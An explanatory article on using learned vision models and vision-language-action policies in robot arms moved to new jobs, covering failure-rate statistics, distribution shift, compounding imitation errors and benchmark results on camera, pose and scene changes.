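# Learned vision in repurposed robots: statistical reliability and physics-based guarantees

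## What does a learned visual model do in a robot, and what changes with a new job?

A learned visual model is a neural network, trained on images, that outputs either what objects are present and where they are, or the action the robot should take. Conventional industrial arms repeat programmed motions, so each part must be in a preset position. An arm with a camera and a learned model can locate the part, and in principle other objects too. A robot's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into its next action. The learned model is the whole policy in some robots and one component of it in others.

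Most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses. According to *π0.5* (2025), a model announcement from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, this is because methods that generalize only weakly can do very well when the robot never leaves the building and engineers fix the objects and their locations beforehand. Repurposing an existing robot means giving it a new object, place, camera position, task or tool, which takes it out of those conditions.

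A robot arm's owner might move it from sorting small metal parts behind a safety fence to unloading glassware from a laboratory washing rack while people work beside it. Companies already advertise robots for work like this second job. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, claims in *Introducing Helix 02* that its robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run with no human intervention.

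### One camera frame through a modular design

In a modular design, networks estimate the state, meaning the physical quantities that matter for control, such as positions, speeds and distances. A separate planner and controller act on that estimate. *Pickalo* (Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for a task close to the metal-sorting job. A UR5e, a common six-joint arm, uses a consumer-grade depth camera on its wrist to pick shiny metal parts out of a full bin.

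The camera takes two images from slightly different positions. One network compares them and computes a distance for every pixel. A second network, trained on about 1,000 computer-rendered images of each part, outlines the individual parts. A third combines each outline with the distances and the part's CAD model (its digital drawing) to estimate the part's pose, which consists of three coordinates for its position and three angles for its orientation.

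The remaining steps use ordinary geometry. A filter discards poses that conflict with the measured distances. A buffer averages estimates from several viewpoints and passes on only parts that the camera has detected at least twice. When the team switched the buffer off, grasp success over 30 minutes fell from 96.3% to 84.2%. The planner has a precomputed list of possible grasps for each type of part. It tries them, starting with the most promising, until it finds one that the arm can reach without a collision, then sends the motion to the robot's controller. The arm moves open loop, with no further images to correct its path. If the gripper's fingers detect a slip, the arm retracts and the cycle starts again with a new image.

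An engineer can inspect every intermediate result in this chain to find out where a failure began. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 173 trials of *TiPToP*, a modular system that also accepts written instructions, and traced each of the 55 failures to a module. Bad grasps caused 31 of them, wrongly reconstructed object shapes 13, errors in recognising objects 6 and the planner 5. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) lists the drawbacks of such pipelines as their many components, planning delay, engineering effort and lack of a unified way to retrain their large pretrained models for continuous robot motion when those models fall short.

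### The same frame through an end-to-end design

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy, built on a pretrained vision-language model, that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to include models that produce an intermediate output, such as program code or a planned trajectory, before the robot moves.

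In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) describe how OpenVLA, an open-source model they installed on a UR5e, processes an image. Two pretrained image networks turn the image into lists of numbers, and a small third network converts these into the format that a language model uses for words. The 7-billion-parameter language model then processes them together with an instruction such as "pick up the apple and place it in the bowl".

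OpenVLA uses a language model to control a robot, so it has to represent movements as text. It divides the range of each of seven action components (three for position, three for orientation, one for the gripper) into 256 intervals, and reassigns the 256 least-used entries in the model's vocabulary to stand for them. The model outputs seven of these entries, one for each component, software converts them into a movement, the arm moves, and the camera takes the next picture. This cycle ran about three times a second on a data-centre processor.

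Later designs are faster. OpenVLA-OFT, a revision of the same model, outputs continuous numbers and predicts several future actions in one pass. π0.5-DROID, the VLA that Shen and colleagues compared with their planner, runs at 15 Hz and outputs actions in chunks of 15. Figure's *Helix* splits the work between a large network that interprets the scene 7 to 9 times a second and a small one that issues joint commands 200 times a second. Physical Intelligence has since developed another model, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) present in *π0.7* as a steerable generalist.

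Shen and colleagues write both designs as one function:

a_t = π(o_t, q_t | L)

Here o_t is the camera image at time t, q_t the position of the robot's joints, L the instruction and a_t the action. Judged only by their inputs and outputs, the two systems are interchangeable. The modular system produces a pose for each part before it produces the action, whereas the VLA need not produce any number that an engineer could read as the distance to a glass or to someone's hand. Producing poses does not make the modular design less dependent on learning, since three of the steps in Pickalo are neural networks.

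### Training, testing and the closed loop

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match a set of examples. For the network that outlines metal parts, the examples are rendered pictures with known outlines. For a VLA, they are mostly demonstrations, which pair camera images with the motions a human operator made the robot perform. Physical Intelligence combined captioned web images, demonstrations from other kinds of robot and about 400 hours of data from the mobile robots it later tested. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples from the new job. The size of that set varies widely. π0.5-DROID used 350 hours of demonstrations, while Hochedel and Lalonde recorded between 30 and 120 episodes for each version of their own dataset.

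Developers then test on material they kept out of training, and their choice of what to keep out determines what the success rate (the share of trials in which the robot completes the task) measures. Physical Intelligence held out whole homes. Figure tested only with items its robots had not handled during training. Tarsi and colleagues tested on the same types of part they had rendered in their training images, so their results apply to new heaps of familiar parts.

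A good score on held-out images does not measure how one error can lead to another when the model controls a robot. If a program that labels photographs makes a mistake, the next photograph is unaffected. A robot usually works in a closed loop, where each action changes what it senses next. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the next image is taken from there, perhaps from a view that no demonstration contained, and the next prediction is likely to be worse. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, notes that detectors which judge one input at a time do not fully capture such failures, because the failures build up from several linked errors along a motion.

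Hochedel and Lalonde ran into this problem on their UR5e, where models that looked promising on recorded data behaved unstably on the physical arm. They attribute the instability to the whole chain from data to control, including mismatched coordinate conventions, timing and image processing. They also note that nearly all their demonstrations were successes, with few examples of recovering from a mistake. The study comes from a single laboratory that judged trajectories mainly by eye, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect.

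A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. A robot can cause one by doing its job. As Pickalo emptied its bin, the remaining parts tended to lie against the walls, where the gripper had trouble reaching them, so the system found a workable grasp less often and its success rate fell slightly. New lighting or a new product can also cause a shift. Agia warns that a small, seemingly indistinguishable change can take a policy beyond the situations its training data supports, with no clear sign that this has happened.

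### Five kinds of new job

Repurposing a robot is a deliberate distribution shift, and it helps to identify which part of the system each change affects. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task by three things: a distribution of starting situations, an instruction, and a success function that scores the robot's whole attempt as 1 or 0. A change is visual if the first images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would now have to act differently. One change can be all three. The taxonomy has no separate category for a new success function, which counts as a change only if it requires the expert to act differently. When a robot changes jobs, the success function deserves separate treatment, alongside the images and the dynamics (how arm, tool and objects move under force).

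| Change | In the example | Images | Dynamics | Definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Metal parts to glassware | Yes: transparency, reflections | Yes: weight, friction, fragility | Yes: nothing chipped or spilled |
| Place | Fenced cell to shared laboratory | Yes: background, light, people in view | Yes: moving people, new surfaces | Yes: nobody hurt |
| Camera | New mounting position | Yes | No | No |
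| Task | Sorting to unloading a rack | Somewhat | Yes: new motions and contacts | Yes |
| Tool or body | Hard fingers to padded ones | Slightly: the gripper is in view | Yes: grip, weight, reach | No |

**Object.** Depth cameras often return missing or distorted distances on transparent objects because the material refracts and reflects light, as *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance* (2026) explains, so the error arises before any learned model processes the data. *TransGraspNet* (2026) had to blacken its vessels with an opaque coating so that an ordinary depth camera could measure correct distances for training. Objects can also differ in ways that an image doesn't show. Gao and colleagues list mass, friction and fragility as hidden properties, and a plastic beaker and a glass one may look alike but need different grips.

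The new object also changes what counts as a successful grasp. Tarsi and colleagues counted a grasp as successful if the part ended up in the target bin, whatever its final pose, and they let the gripper brush against neighbouring parts because metal tolerates it. Neither rule would work for a rack of glasses, and a vessel that holds liquid also has to stay upright.

A fence keeps people out of the arm's path, so the policy doesn't have to deal with them. When the robot moves to the shared laboratory, people cross the camera's view, which alters the images, and they move while the arm moves. Their movement causes the most trouble for open-loop motion. Shen and colleagues report that their plan-once approach suffices when the scene is static and fails when objects move. Success now also includes avoiding harm to bystanders, whom the fence previously protected.

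**Camera.** A new mounting position leaves the glasses, the arm and the goal as they were, but it changes every image. In a modular system the position enters through an explicit formula. To convert a point from camera coordinates to room coordinates, TiPToP computes

p_world = T_arm · T_cam · p_cam

where T_cam describes how the camera sits on the arm and T_arm where the arm is at that moment. If T_cam is wrong by one degree of rotation, a point half a metre away shifts by about 9 mm, and Shen and colleagues note that errors under a centimetre in following a planned path can already spoil a grasp. The remedy is to measure T_cam again. A VLA that learned from raw images has no such entry to correct. The relation between a pixel and a movement sits in its weights, and its owner either trained it on varied viewpoints or has to collect demonstrations from the new one.

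**Task.** Sorting ends when a part drops into the right bin. To unload a rack, a robot has to remove items in the right order, withdraw each one carefully and place it, and someone has to specify all of this. Shen and colleagues taught their modular system to wipe a whiteboard in under a day by adding a few symbolic rules and a wiping controller. A VLA usually learns a new task from more demonstrations. Figure claims in *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* that the model that had folded laundry and rearranged packages learned to handle dishes with only new data. The announcement also mentions slippery and fragile items and racks with only centimetres of tolerance, a stricter standard than dropping parts into a bin.

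**Tool or body.** Padded fingers grip differently from hard ones and weigh a different amount, though the rack and the goal stay the same. Pickalo's list of grasps depends on the shape of one gripper, so a new gripper requires a new list. Moving TiPToP to a different arm took a few hours and involved a geometric description of the robot, a set of spheres for collision checks, and new camera and controller interfaces. With a VLA, the difficulty is that the same seven output numbers produce a different movement if the new arm measures positions from a different origin or on a different scale. Hochedel and Lalonde count such conventions among the causes of their unstable runs.

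Gao and colleagues study one change at a time, but moving a robot from metal parts to glassware changes the object, place and task together, and very probably the gripper and camera too.

### Two kinds of promise

The supplier of the sorting arm might offer its owner two assurances, that the arm succeeded in 97% of trials and that it cannot exceed a given speed near a person. The 97% figure is realistic, since Tarsi and colleagues measured a median grasp success of 97% over 30 half-hour runs, all with one cylindrical part.

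The formal version of a measured failure rate is a statistical guarantee, which bounds the probability of failure for situations drawn from the same distribution as the test data. It assumes the same parts, bin, camera, gripper and scoring rule as the trials. In a half-hour run of about 300 picks, a 3% failure rate means roughly nine failed grasps. Each failure loses a few seconds with metal parts, but with glassware some may break a glass, even though the failure rate is the same.

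The second is a physics-based guarantee if it is backed by a proof from equations of motion that a limit is never crossed while the stated assumptions hold. These assumptions may include the weight of the tool and load, the strength of the brakes, and a correct value for the distance to the nearest person. A new gripper changes the weight. Once the fence is removed, something has to measure the distance, and if a camera does it, a learned visual model supplies one of the quantities in the proof.

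## What does a measured success rate promise?

A robot that succeeds in 63 of 70 trials has a measured success rate of 90%. Its true success rate, the share of successes over an endless series of such trials, may be higher or lower, since another 70 trials would probably give a slightly different count. Calculating how far off the measured rate might be requires assuming that every trial has the same probability of success and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next.

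Under those assumptions, the number of successes follows the binomial distribution, and the uncertainty is usually expressed as a Clopper-Pearson interval. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which 63 or more successes in 70 trials would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which 63 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The chip company NVIDIA, which also publishes simulators for testing robots, calculates an interval from 80.5% to 95.9% for this case. With 1,030 trials and the same measured 90%, the interval narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%. With nine successes in ten trials, it runs from 55.5% to 99.7%. The 95% confidence means that, over many such experiments, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. NVIDIA adds that most published benchmarks run too few trials to show a statistically significant difference between two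 policies.

The metal-sorting system Pickalo achieved 97% grasp success over about 9,000 picks. If the picks were independent, the confidence interval would extend only about 0.4 percentage points either side of that figure. But picks from one heap are not fully independent, because a part that rolls against the wall makes several later picks harder. Conditions that stayed the same throughout, such as the camera mounting and the type of part, were sampled only once, however many picks the robot made. More picks would narrow the interval for that bin but provide no evidence about the success rate at a second one.

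The interval also applies only to success as the scoring rule defines it. NVIDIA describes a simulated run in which the policy put all the plastic bottles in a bin, as instructed, and then added an orange. The run still technically counted as a success. Similarly, if success means only that every glass reached the shelf, a run in which the robot chipped two glasses would count.

### Trials with no failure

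For glass, and even more for people, the useful number is an upper limit on the failure rate. If a robot fails with probability p in each trial, the probability that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1% or more, this probability is below 5% for n = 299. So 299 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the robot fails at most 1% of the time.

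Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

for small p, so each tenfold improvement in the claim requires about ten times as many trials. A single failure along the way raises the requirement by more than half.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Needed with no failure | Needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of trials fail | 29 trials | 46 trials |
| At most 1% of trials fail | 299 trials | 473 trials |
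| At most 0.1% of trials fail | 2,995 trials | about 4,740 trials |
| At most one dangerous failure per million hours | about 3 million hours | about 4.7 million hours |

An ordinary laboratory could test the 1% claim. At four minutes a rack, the length of Figure's dishwasher run, 299 racks take about 20 hours. Even a robot with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the claim, could fail the test, because it has about one chance in four of failing at least once in 299 trials.

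Claims about injuries usually give a rate per hour, as do the performance levels that machinery safety standards use to grade protective functions. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 0.05 at t ≈ 3/λ. To support a claim of one dangerous failure per million hours with 95% confidence, a robot would have to run for about 3 million hours without one, or about 342 years nonstop.

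Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about software for uses such as aircraft control. They class failure rates between one per thousand hours and one per ten million hours as "moderate reliability", so the 342-year test would support only a moderate claim. For a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, they calculate that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies running at once.

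In Butler and Finelli's formula, software that handles K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) of failing at least once in t hours. π0.5-DROID, the VLA that runs at 15 Hz, makes about 54,000 decisions an hour, so a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours would allow it one dangerous decision in about 54 billion. Butler and Finelli assume that p is the same for every input. They note that a changing p would make the testing problem harder, and p does change for a robot whose errors lead to further errors.

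Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They ask what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their model, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system survives the next 1,000. If an observer wants an even chance that it survives the next million hours after testing it for only 1,000, nearly all of that confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the test. The developer's record might supply some of it, but less than it seems to. If a supplier has converted ten robots to new jobs without trouble, and an eleventh conversion is comparable, the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past successes,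 puts the chance of another success at 11 in 12. Even this estimate is considered optimistic, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are.

A thousand identical robots would accumulate 3 million hours in about 125 days, so a large manufacturer could, in principle, support a claim that no laboratory can. But the fleet has to run one fixed version of the policy, in settings representative of the ones the claim is about. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long period without failures. Retraining a neural network on its mistakes adjusts weights that affect its output everywhere, so the hours logged before retraining are weak evidence about the new version. Repairs also improve reliability more and more slowly as testing continues. In one command-and-control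 system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, a nearly twelvefold increase in cumulative test time raised the estimated mean time to the next failure less than fourfold, because testing tends to expose the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones.

### The same robot in a new setting

Littlewood and Strigini write that when people speak loosely of a product's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from measurements in another. There is a mathematical limit on how much reliability can fall between the two, but calculating it requires knowing how different the environments are.

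Call the distribution of situations in the old tests P and the distribution in the new job Q. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event A:

d = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no situation in common. "The robot fails" is one such event, so its probability cannot differ by more than d:

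failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + d

If a robot fails in 1% of its old trials and d is 0.2, it may fail in up to 21% of the new ones.

The glassware job shows how this can happen. Suppose that 80% of the items in the rack are plastic beakers like those in the robot's tests, where it failed on 1%, and the other 20% are thin flasks it has never handled. If it breaks every flask, it fails on 0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8% of items, just below the limit. If it fails on only 1% of the flasks, the overall rate stays at 1%, although d is still 0.2. The distance measures how much has changed, not whether the change affects the robot's performance, so the bound gives a maximum failure rate but doesn't predict the actual one.

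To use the bound, an engineer needs an upper limit on d, which is very hard to get for images. A colour photograph of modest size consists of several hundred thousand numbers, so two samples of photographs will practically never share an identical image, even if they come from the same camera on the same afternoon. Comparing the samples image by image therefore gives a naive estimate of 1 for d. An engineer can instead train a second network to tell old images from new ones, but this gives only a lower limit on d. If the network correctly flags 70% of the new images and wrongly flags 10% of the old ones, d must be at least 0.6, because the network has found an event whose probabilities differ by that much. A better network might find a larger difference.

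Even an exact value of d for images might overstate or understate the risk. Remounting the camera changes every picture, which can push d so close to 1 that the bound allows a failure rate of 100%, although a policy trained on varied viewpoints may still work well. Understating the risk is more dangerous. Two racks may produce the same images while the glasses in one of them are wet, and d for images would miss that difference. The bound holds only if the "situation" includes everything that affects the outcome, including hidden properties such as friction.

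A developer can also make P uninformative by testing on scenes much like those in the training data. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, criticise popular simulated benchmarks for this overlap and argue that it makes high scores weak evidence of how far a policy generalises. They took policies trained only on recordings of real robots and tested them on 120 simulated household tasks that the policies had not practised. The best, a version of π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, whereas models of the same generation have scored above 90% on other benchmarks. Some of that gap may come from the difference between rendered and real images.

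### Why errors grow when the robot acts

In a closed loop, a robot's own actions create many of the situations it meets, which the bound on a new setting does not account for. Imitation learning, which trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations, normally assumes that test examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the training examples. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the policy's actions break that assumption, and that the additional loss from its mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

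The reasoning takes only a few steps. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the expert would reach. Give every time step a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 means that things are going as badly as possible. Until its first mistake, the robot is in a situation the expert could also have reached, so the mistake rate measured in training applies. By step t, the probability that it has made a mistake is at most about tε if mistakes are spread evenly. After a mistake it may be somewhere no demonstration covers, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. Adding up these costs over T steps gives about εT²/2, and allowing for mistakes that cluster at the start gives the general bound

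extra cost ≤ εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time can incur an extra cost of up to 10 out of a possible 100. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that the cost does grow this way in some tasks.

When a single mistake can ruin a task, as when a robot drops a glass, the chance of making at least one mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a mistake and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. For a four-minute unloading run at 15 actions a second, which has 3,600 steps, it is 97%. Robots do complete runs of that length, so most mistakes must be harmless or correctable. A closed loop can let the robot detect that the gripper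 has drifted and steer it back, if it has learned how. Feedback can shrink or enlarge errors, depending on what the policy does in situations slightly off the demonstrated path.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed to collect data in exactly those situations. In their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the expert first demonstrates the task and a policy learns from the demonstrations. The learned policy then takes control while the expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The team adds these corrections to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats the cycle. The bound on the extra cost becomes

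extra cost ≤ uεT, plus a constant that does not grow with T

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same ε and T, the main term is 0.1 instead of 10.

That hundredfold improvement depends on several conditions. The expert must be able to recover quickly from a mistake. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, as when a glass is dropped and hits the floor, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. The number of training rounds must also grow roughly in proportion to uT, and ε now refers to the best available policy's error over all the situations collected in those rounds, which is a harder test than the expert's own path. The method was demonstrated on video games, where an early, clumsy policy does no damage. A half-trained arm practising on laboratory glassware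 can break it, although padded mock-ups could reduce the damage in the early rounds.

The policy can also change the distribution of situations after testing, even if nobody retrains it. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. They studied a four-legged robot that walks through rooms full of chairs and uses a pretrained network to draw boxes around obstacles. Engineers can measure the network's errors on calibration data (examples held back from training) and enlarge the boxes enough that the rate of missed obstacles should stay below a chosen limit. But larger boxes lead the planner to choose different routes, and from those routes the robot sees the chairs at angles that may be rare in the calibration data.

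The team tested this in 100 simulated rooms. A calibration based on the average error over rooms and robot positions exceeded the permitted rate of missed obstacles at every limit they tried, while one based on the worst error across sampled positions in each room stayed within that rate. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the team counted a miss at any moment of a run, as an owner who cares about collisions would, and an average over positions is a weaker standard.

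### Imitating continuous movements

The εT² bound counts an action as either right or wrong, which suits a game controller with a few buttons. A robot arm outputs positions or speeds, and a policy that commands 10.01 mm where the expert would have commanded 10 mm has, strictly speaking, chosen a different action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this difference matters, using a learning problem in which n examples are enough to bring the average error down to about 1/n. The probability of matching the expert exactly remains zero in that problem, so ε equals 1 and the bound is useless.

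One might expect small errors in continuous movements to stay small, at least in a stable system. Stability here means that two copies of the system that start slightly apart, or receive slightly different commands, draw together again. If x and x′ are their states and u and u′ their commands, then

‖x_t − x′_t‖ ≤ Cρ^(t−1) ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + C Σ ρ^(t−1−k) ‖u_k − u′_k‖

where the sum runs over the earlier steps k, C is a constant and ρ is below 1, so the effect of any disturbance fades. With ρ = 0.9, command errors of at most 1 mm can never push the system more than 10C mm off course, however long the task lasts.

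Simchowitz and colleagues show that imitation can fail badly even so. They construct a family of problems with stable dynamics, a smooth expert and an expert whose corrections also keep the system stable. For any learned policy that is smooth and chooses each action from the current state alone, with at most some random noise that does not depend on the state, there is a problem in the family where the error during execution is at least of the order of

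1.05^H × ε_n

up to a fixed cap. H is the number of steps, and ε_n is the small error achievable on the expert's own data. After 100 steps the multiplier is about 130, and after 200 it is about 17,000, so the error soon reaches the cap. The constants depend on the problem, and the construction is a worst case, so the formula doesn't predict how far a particular arm will stray.

The trouble comes from feedback through the learned policy. Under the stability formula, small command errors cause only small deviations, but a policy that reacts to its own deviation may respond with a larger command error, which causes a larger deviation. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations contain too little information to tell which system the robot is in. Sending no commands would be safe in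 both, since both are stable by themselves, but it would not imitate either expert. If the learner knew the dynamics, which demonstrations can fail to reveal however many steps they cover, it could reject every policy that destabilises the system.

Action chunking, a common practice in robot learning, can reduce accumulated error. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot executes several of them before the policy uses a new camera image. In simulations of their own difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the accumulated error. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) then proved why in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. While a chunk runs, the commands do not react to the robot's deviation, so in a stable system the deviation has time to shrink before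 the policy responds to it. If the chunks are long enough, the total deviation is at most a constant multiple of the policy's error on the expert's data, and the constant does not depend on the length of the task. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

Predicting a chunk helps only if the robot carries it out. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of hanging up a tool in simulation, a task known to be difficult. The same trained model's success rate rose sharply when it executed slightly longer chunks before observing the state again. The policies received the exact state of the simulated world instead of camera images, so the experiment isolates the effect of acting from errors in vision.

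The theorem requires a system that is stable without the policy. An arm that receives target positions and has a fast built-in controller to reach them usually qualifies while it moves through free space. Where the dynamics are unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations has exponential error in the worst case, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues analyse an easy way to change them, in which the team adds small random disturbances to the expert's commands as the robot executes them but records the commands the expert intended. The resulting data show how the expert recovers from small deviations. Hochedel and Lalonde found few such recoveries in their own recordings. Some demonstrations must stay undisturbed, or the policy will have an error that grows with the size of the disturbances.

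This method collects data in one round and doesn't need an expert to correct each new version of the policy. On a simulated running robot, it did about as well as methods that collect data over several rounds. The guarantee covers small deviations from the expert's path when the dynamics are smooth, meaning that a slight change in position or command never causes a sudden jump in the system's response.

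### Contact, friction and people

Contact is not smooth. A gripper that stops a tenth of a millimetre short of a glass exerts no force on it, but one that goes slightly too far may crack it. Contact can also break the stability condition behind action chunking. Two runs with slightly different grip forces may end with one glass on the shelf and the other on the floor, and nothing in the physics makes the runs converge again. The theorems therefore apply much better to the arm's approach to the rack than to lifting a glass out.

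Corrective data can help with contact by showing the robot how to regrip a glass that has begun to tilt, but it can't help with differences that the camera doesn't register. Suppose one glass in twenty is wet but looks dry, and the grip that suits dry glasses drops half of the wet ones. An image-only policy that uses this grip will fail on 2.5% of all glasses from this cause, however much data it is trained on. A firmer grip for every glass would hold the wet ones but might crack the thin ones. To do better, the robot needs another source of the missing information, such as force sensors in its fingers. Pickalo can retry after a slip because the part falls back into a bin of metal, but a dropped glass may break.

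A fixed set of test scenes cannot represent how people respond to the robot. Dixit and colleagues limit their guarantee to rooms with stationary obstacles. Unlike a chair, a laboratory worker may step back from a fast arm and reach past a slow one. The distribution of human positions therefore depends on the robot's policy, and an owner who tests a cautious version and later raises its speed also changes how the people around it behave.

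Action chunks make the robot slower to react to those people. If a policy runs at 15 Hz and carries out all 15 actions of a chunk, the robot moves for a full second without using a new image, long enough for someone to put a hand into the rack. Shorter chunks let it react sooner but protect less against accumulating error. A separate sensor that can stop the arm in the middle of a chunk avoids this tradeoff. People's habits also change with experience. Colleagues who kept their distance during the first week of trials may lean over the rack by the third month, but the first week's success rate was measured while they were still cautious.

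## How far does performance fall when the camera, scene, object or task changes?

The total variation bound limits how high a failure rate can rise in a new setting but doesn't predict the actual rate. Researchers measure that by taking a policy with a high success rate, changing one thing and rerunning the test. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in simulation for ten VLAs and seven kinds of change. They started from LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 tasks on which six of the ten models succeed more than 94% of the time. For each kind of change they generated about 2,000 altered tasks, enough to keep the confidence intervals within about two percentage points either side.

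The camera changes affect only the external camera, which views the scene from outside the arm. The team moved it up to twice as far away, swung it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. They varied the arm's starting pose by shifting its joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, which is about 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is the radian, as is usual in simulators. A language model reworded the instructions. The remaining changes altered the colour and direction of the light, the textures of walls and tabletops, the sharpness of the image (through blur and fog) and the layout (by adding objects or moving the target). The table gives the success rates in per cent, with averages over the ten models in the last row.

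| Model | Original | Camera | Start pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all tasks jointly | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
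| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Average | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 50.8 | 60.9 |

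π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 59.7% and 37.2%, but lost less than 5 points to new backgrounds. On average, the models lost 62 points to camera changes, 60 to starting poses and 23 to backgrounds. The averages cover very different models, though. New lighting cost the original OpenVLA 72 points and the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT only 6.

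Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. That seems fair for the starting poses, but moving a camera 75 degrees to the side or to twice the distance makes it a new installation. The camera results therefore apply to remounted cameras and don't show how much performance would fall if the camera bracket were knocked slightly.

The loss from changing the starting pose is more surprising, because the scene, the goal and most of the image stay the same. Compounding errors may explain it, since if nearly all the demonstrations begin from one pose, an arm that starts elsewhere is off the demonstrated path from its first step. An owner can avoid much of the problem by using ordinary code to move the arm to the standard pose before the policy starts. Interruptions are harder to handle, because if someone in the shared laboratory triggers a safety stop, the arm may halt with a glass half out of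 the rack, and the policy would have to resume from a pose that few demonstrations contain.

### Moving the camera

A wrist camera moves with the arm, so moving the external camera doesn't change the wrist camera's close-up view of the gripper and the object. OpenVLA-OFT, which uses both cameras, still succeeded in 59.7% of attempts after the external one moved, compared with 16.8% for the version without a wrist camera. Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out every camera, so the models depend on images. Three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts when only the external camera was blacked out.

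A wrist camera isn't enough by itself, since π0 also accepts images from several cameras and still fell to 15.8%. The experiment left the wrist camera in its usual position. A new gripper or bracket could shift that camera too, and these results don't measure the resulting loss in performance.

Training on varied views helped much more. The team fine-tuned the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra simulated demonstrations, and its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. For changed starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. (These rates come from a slightly harder set of tasks than the table, because the team had removed tasks that most models solved.)

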